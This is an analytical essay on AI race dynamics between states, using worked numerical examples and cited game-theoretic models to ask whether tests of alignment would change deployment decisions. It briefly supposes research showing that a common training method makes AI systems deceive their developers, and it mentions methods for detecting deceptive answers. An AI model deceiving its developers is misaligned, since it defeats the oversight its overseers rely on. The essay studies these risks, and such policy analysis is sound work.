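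Published rules elsewhere mostly do not cover the systems this argument concerns. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems but excludes those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not set requirements for systems a ministry buys for its own use. Britain's Ministry of Defence comes closer with its 2022 ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A supplier can demonstrate reliability under conditions that testers can reproduce, but this does not show how the system would behave in a crisis that they cannot reproduce.

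### What contracts can reveal about the value of alignment

Economists often infer what buyers value from what they pay. This works well for qualities the buyer can see. If two cars differ only in fuel consumption, the difference in price shows roughly what drivers will pay to save fuel. Nobody can make the same comparison for alignment, because no state has chosen between two systems that it knew differed only in alignment.

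In the United States, the Pentagon wanted freedom to use systems for any lawful purpose, protection for its data, several suppliers and fast delivery. Members of Congress wanted limits on use and reports of incidents. A ministry that cared little about alignment might have asked for the same things as one that cared a great deal but saw no way to check it. The Pentagon's instruction in January 2026 to accept "imperfect alignment" rather than move too slowly seems to fit a buyer that cared little better. The laws that set up assessment teams, and the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models, seem to fit a state that would pay to know more better. Rivalry with other states may partly explain both the instruction and the efforts to assess models.

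A ministry could learn something about its own preferences by asking each developer for two bids, one for the standard system and one that adds specified alignment work its inspectors could confirm. If it accepted the more expensive bid only once inspectors had confirmed the work, then doubt about whether the work was done had been limiting what it would pay. If it still chose the cheaper bid, it either cared less about the risk than the example assumes or did not believe the work would succeed, and its officials would have to explain which reason applied.

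## Whether better evidence would change what a racing state does

When a ministry accepts the more expensive bid only after its inspectors have confirmed the work, it is acting on evidence. Decision theory defines the value of information as the gain a decision-maker expects from seeing evidence before choosing. If no result would change the choice, that value is zero, however accurate the evidence is.

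### Three states and one test

Suppose a state can deploy a powerful AI system now and gain $B$, or wait and get 0. If it deploys a misaligned system, it also loses 100. If $p$ is the chance of misalignment, deploying brings $B - 100p$ on average, so the state deploys when $B$ is greater than $100p$. Before choosing, it can run a test that passes 99 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. This test is probably much better than any a buyer has today.

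A confident state would gain 30 and puts the chance of misalignment at 20 per cent. Without the test it deploys and expects $30 - 20 = 10$. With the test it deploys only after a pass. An aligned system passes with probability $0.8 \times 0.99 = 0.792$ and a misaligned one with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, so the state now expects

$$0.812 \times 30 - 0.02 \times 100 \approx 22.$$

A cautious state would also gain 30 but puts the chance of misalignment at 40 per cent, so without the test it waits. After a pass, that chance falls to about 6 per cent, and the state deploys. The table assumes that a desperate state puts the chance of misalignment at 20 per cent. Such a state would gain 110, more than it could lose, so it deploys even after a failed test.

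| | Confident | Cautious | Desperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice without the test | Deploy | Wait | Deploy |
| Choice with the test | Deploy after a pass | Deploy after a pass | Deploy |
| Expected payoff without the test | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Expected payoff with the test | 22 | 15 | 90 |
| Chance of fielding a misaligned system without the test | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of fielding a misaligned system with the test | 2% | 4% | 20% |

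A race can turn a confident state into a desperate one. Suppose the confident state would lose 80 if it waited and a rival deployed first. Deploying is then worth $30 + 80 = 110$ more to it than waiting, before counting the risk of misalignment. The test becomes worthless to the state, even though its own system hasn't changed.

The test's value also depends on its accuracy. If nine in ten misaligned systems passed, the test would be worth only about 1 to the confident state and nothing to the cautious state, which would wait even after a pass.

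The desperate state still has a reason to want alignment. Work that cut the chance of misalignment from 20 to 2 per cent would be worth 18 to it. It would also value the test if it could choose between two suppliers. Suppose each offers a system with a 20 per cent chance of misalignment, and the two chances are independent. The state tests one system, deploys it if it passes, and deploys the other if it doesn't. Its chance of fielding a misaligned system falls to

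$$0.02 + 0.188 \times 0.2 \approx 5.8 \text{ per cent},$$

so the test is worth about 14. A state that would never hold back can therefore still pay for evidence about which system to buy. The benefit disappears if both developers use similar methods and their systems are always misaligned together.

### When reassurance adds risk

The cautious state takes a risk it would otherwise have avoided, because the test makes the system look safer. This is risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster.

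*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states. In each period, a state either waits or deploys some version of a new technology. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster, which means a loss of 1 for each state. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between them. States learn over time how to deploy a given version more safely, so they have a reason to wait.

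In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent, both states deploy it at every stage. Just above 17 per cent, the state that is behind holds off, and the overall chance of disaster falls. Above about 20 per cent, the leader holds off too. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely. These figures describe the least dangerous outcome that fits both states' incentives, so real states could do worse.

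A large enough improvement in safety reduces the overall risk. Safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals may already be deploying the most powerful versions of their systems and so have less restraint left to give up.

In Stafford and colleagues' model the technology becomes safer, whereas a test changes only what a state believes, and the state may trust the test too much. If the cautious state thinks that 10 per cent of misaligned systems pass, but 90 per cent actually do, its chance of fielding a misaligned system is 36 per cent. Its true expected payoff is then about $-7$, and it would have done better to wait.

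If the test is as good as the cautious state thinks, deploying after a pass is sensible from that state's point of view, but other countries may disagree. Suppose a misaligned system would cause them a total loss of 400. The 4 per cent chance of misalignment gives them an average loss of 16, slightly more than the 15 the cautious state gains. But when the confident state uses the same test, it reduces other countries' average loss by 72. In a group of cautious and confident states like these, the test would increase the number of misaligned systems in service only if cautious states outnumbered confident ones by more than 4.5 to 1.

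### When no result would stop a state

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can make states ignore even an enormous danger. The model is an option game, in which each of two states holds an option to deploy and can choose when to use it. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$ and wins a prize $V$ if its system is aligned, which has probability $\pi$. If the system is misaligned, both states lose $D$. When the winner takes the whole prize, the leader and the follower expect

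$$L = \pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1 - \pi)D.$$

The difference is $\pi V - I$, which does not contain $D$. A state therefore prefers leading to following whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.8, $I$ is 8 and $D$ is 100. A state will deploy first for any prize above 10, even though it can expect to lose overall if the prize is below 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If $D$ were 1,000, the upper limit would rise to 260 and the lower limit would stay at 10.

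The danger cancels out because the state compares leading with following, which assumes that someone is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for a year, the state would compare $L$ with zero, and $D$ would count again. Whether the danger affects the state's choice therefore depends largely on whether the rival is about to deploy.

The danger also counts if one system is safer than the other. Tan shows that leading then becomes more attractive by

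$$D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}),$$

which he calls the "saviour premium". If a pass raised a state's confidence in its own system from 0.8 to 0.975, while the rival's stayed at 0.8, the premium would be 17.5, and the state would be willing to deploy for a smaller prize. The formula also works in reverse. A failure would lower that confidence to about 0.04 and make the premium about $-76$, so for a prize of 100 the state would rather let its rival go first. Bad news about one state's own system can therefore stop it. Bad news about every system mostly cancels out, because it affects the choice only by making the prize less likely.

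Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize could restore some caution. With the numbers above, a share of about 42 per cent would raise the lower limit from 10 to 60, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states taken together.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue that warnings from evaluations are worth little if a developer cannot stop. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer must keep its systems' capabilities within the range it can handle safely. Evaluations can warn the developer that it is about to leave that range.

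However, they deny that racing is in a state's interest in the first place. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever the other state does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because haste increases several catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not stay dominant. Its lead could be too small, or rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

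In the earlier example, this means telling the desperate state that it has overestimated $B$. If it lowered its estimate from 110 to 30, it would become a confident state and find the test useful. Evidence about how much a state would gain by winning could therefore change its behaviour more than evidence about alignment.

Even with the revised numbers, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the numbers only rank the outcomes. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

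### When both states have to hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show what evidence might do when two states share it. Each state chooses steady or accelerated development. The first to succeed gets $F$ and the second gets $S$. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost $c$. A steady state facing an accelerating one succeeds first with probability $x$, which is below one half. Accelerating against a steady rival pays only if

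$$(0.5 - x)(F - S) > c.$$

Suppose $x$ is 0.3, $F$ is 100 and $S$ is 0, so the left side is 20. If $c$ is 15, each state accelerates whatever the other does. If $c$ is 25, neither gains by accelerating first. But both accelerating is also stable, because a state whose rival accelerates bears $c$ whether or not it accelerates too.

Evidence that raised both states' estimate of $c$ from 15 to 25 would therefore make restraint possible but not guarantee it. If both states were already holding back, a reassuring test result that lowered their estimate from 25 to 15 would lead both to accelerate, and each would then face an expected loss of 15 that it had been avoiding.

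Abraham and colleagues assume that both states assess the danger the same way. Suppose instead that the evidence convinces only one of them that $c$ is 25, while the other still thinks it is 15 and accelerates. The convinced state expects $50 - 25 = 25$ from accelerating and $30 - 25 = 5$ from steady development, so it still accelerates despite the evidence.

This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating state creates all the danger. If a second accelerating state doubled the loss to 50, the convinced state would expect 0 from accelerating and 5 from steady development, so it would hold back even if its rival accelerated. A state that alone sees the danger therefore has to estimate how much danger it would add by accelerating.

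States also respond to information about each other's progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities, which is different from learning whether their systems are aligned. In the model, investing in safety lowers a state's performance, $k$, and state 1 beats state 2 with probability

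$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose one of two evenly matched states neglects safety and gains a lead of 0.3. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 57 per cent if $m$ is 1, but to 95 per cent if $m$ is 10.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find that they are far apart, or cut back on safety if they find that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness lowers the overall risk unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A detailed report on an alignment test could have the same effects if it also reveals how capable the tested system is.

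Even states that agree about the danger may not stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that know how the risk of disaster grows as they advance, and suggests that the model may also apply to states. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop.

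Each firm may also suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. When trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. This suggests that good evidence of misalignment would work better if each state could also reliably see whether the other had acted on it.

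### Who has to be convinced

Evidence can change a state's decision only if its decision-makers understand the evidence or trust someone who does. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) suggests that competition could lead to safer systems if consumers want them and "can tell the difference". In the forum discussion that followed, one participant proposed that a developer with an aligned system might find a way to prove to the world that the system is aligned. If rivals could not copy the proof, the developer would gain an economic advantage.

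A critic expected few customers to switch, arguing that ethical and environmental labels have little effect on what people buy and that hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI lost its safety team. The critic added that the proof would be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check it. The first participant replied that alignment benefits the buyer personally, unlike most of what ethical labels certify, and that customers could trust a safety institute or a regulator, since people often rely on a few experts.

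The reply is stronger for states than for ordinary customers, since a state can employ some of those few hundred people. But a leader who relies on experts has to consider whether they are reporting honestly. Suppose the cautious state's leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the testing agency would report a pass whatever the result. The leader would still deploy after a reported pass, but the chance of deploying a misaligned system would rise from 4 to about 15 per cent, and the value of the test would fall from 15 to about 7.5.

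A rival government would trust the agency even less. If it put the chance of an automatic pass at 90 per cent, a reported pass would be only 1.1 times as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one. Evidence that is decisive for the state that owns the system might therefore hardly change its rival's view. Joint tests could narrow this difference, but each state would have to let the other's experts examine a system it may want to keep secret.

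Even a rival that believed the proof of alignment might not be reassured. An aligned system does what its owner intends, and the owner may intend to dominate the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war and the misuse of aligned AI among the catastrophic risks that solving alignment would not remove by itself. The proof could therefore increase a rival's fear of defeat while reducing its fear of an accident. To feel safe, the rival would also need evidence of how the owner planned to use the system.

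### Publishing the methods

States could also publish their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations while keeping their capabilities secret, as the online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers, for example, publishing it would make rival systems safer too. According to the essay, a state would lose little by doing this, because such methods help it keep control of its AI but not build a more powerful one.

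The essay grants that safety and capabilities are not fully separable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. The essay suggests removing details that would improve capabilities from what is shared, and accepting a small loss where that is impossible. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also notes that some safety measures may advance capabilities or require advanced capabilities to work. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings seem easier to share safely than a complete training procedure.

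The essay concedes that intelligence and defence agencies would probably refuse to publish voluntarily. It proposes that legislatures compel them, with an independent authority to decide what counts as an alignment method and international inspections modelled on those for nuclear material. These measures would be hard to introduce during a race, when officials could claim that almost any disclosure helps the enemy.

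Sharing safety research can also cause risk compensation. A published method might lower a rival's chance of misalignment from 40 to 20 per cent. If the rival is desperate and would have deployed anyway, the method halves the danger. If the rival is cautious and deploys only because of the method, the danger from its system rises from zero to 20 per cent. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest making less powerful versions safer, so that states choose those instead.

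Publishing an alignment method would let a rival's experts check whether it works, but the rival would still have to trust the state to use it. A buyer could write published methods into its contracts as a standard for inspectors to check against.

### Evidence that a system is misaligned

A state in a race usually plans to deploy already, so only evidence of misalignment could change its plan. On the test in the example, a failure is also more informative than a pass. An aligned system is about ten times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, while a misaligned system is 90 times as likely to fail as an aligned one. One failure raises the confident state's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 20 to about 96 per cent.

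Evidence of misalignment may also be easier to share. If researchers find that a common training method makes systems deceive their developers, a rival state can repeat the experiment on its own systems. It then doesn't have to trust the state that published the result, which it might suspect of trying to slow its progress.

In the 2024 forum discussion, the participant who hoped for a proof of alignment also thought strong evidence of this kind would make every AI project work harder on the problem. The critic expected the evidence to be unclear and people to interpret it differently, and put the chance that it would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at about 30 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a shared solution to alignment. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra gives the first participant's view some support, since OpenAI acted on bad test results despite having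 strong competitors, but a government that feared defeat by another state might not do the same.

Bad news about one state's system could also encourage its rival to deploy sooner. In Tan's formula, a state has more reason to deploy first if it thinks its rival's system is less safe than its own. A public failure might therefore slow the state that suffered it but speed up its rival, unless the rival believed the first state had stopped.

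Tan predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful that a shared sense of danger could make restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference partly to timing, since states in their RAND model choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, while his model starts with the race under way.

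A second version of the RAND model, in which the states choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, also suggests that timing matters. Accelerating is tempting when $c$ is 15. In that case, if there is a 10 per cent chance in each round that one of the states will develop general AI, restraint is stable as long as steady development brings at least 0.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, steady development has to bring at least 5 more. Evidence of danger may therefore do the most good while the technology still seems distant, although fewer people are likely to take it seriously then.

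The Manhattan Project came close to testing whether such evidence could stop a state at war. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations. These showed that the disaster was improbable, and the project tested the bomb in July 1945, although some of its physicists were still worried. Because the result was reassuring, nobody knows whether a worse result would have stopped the test.
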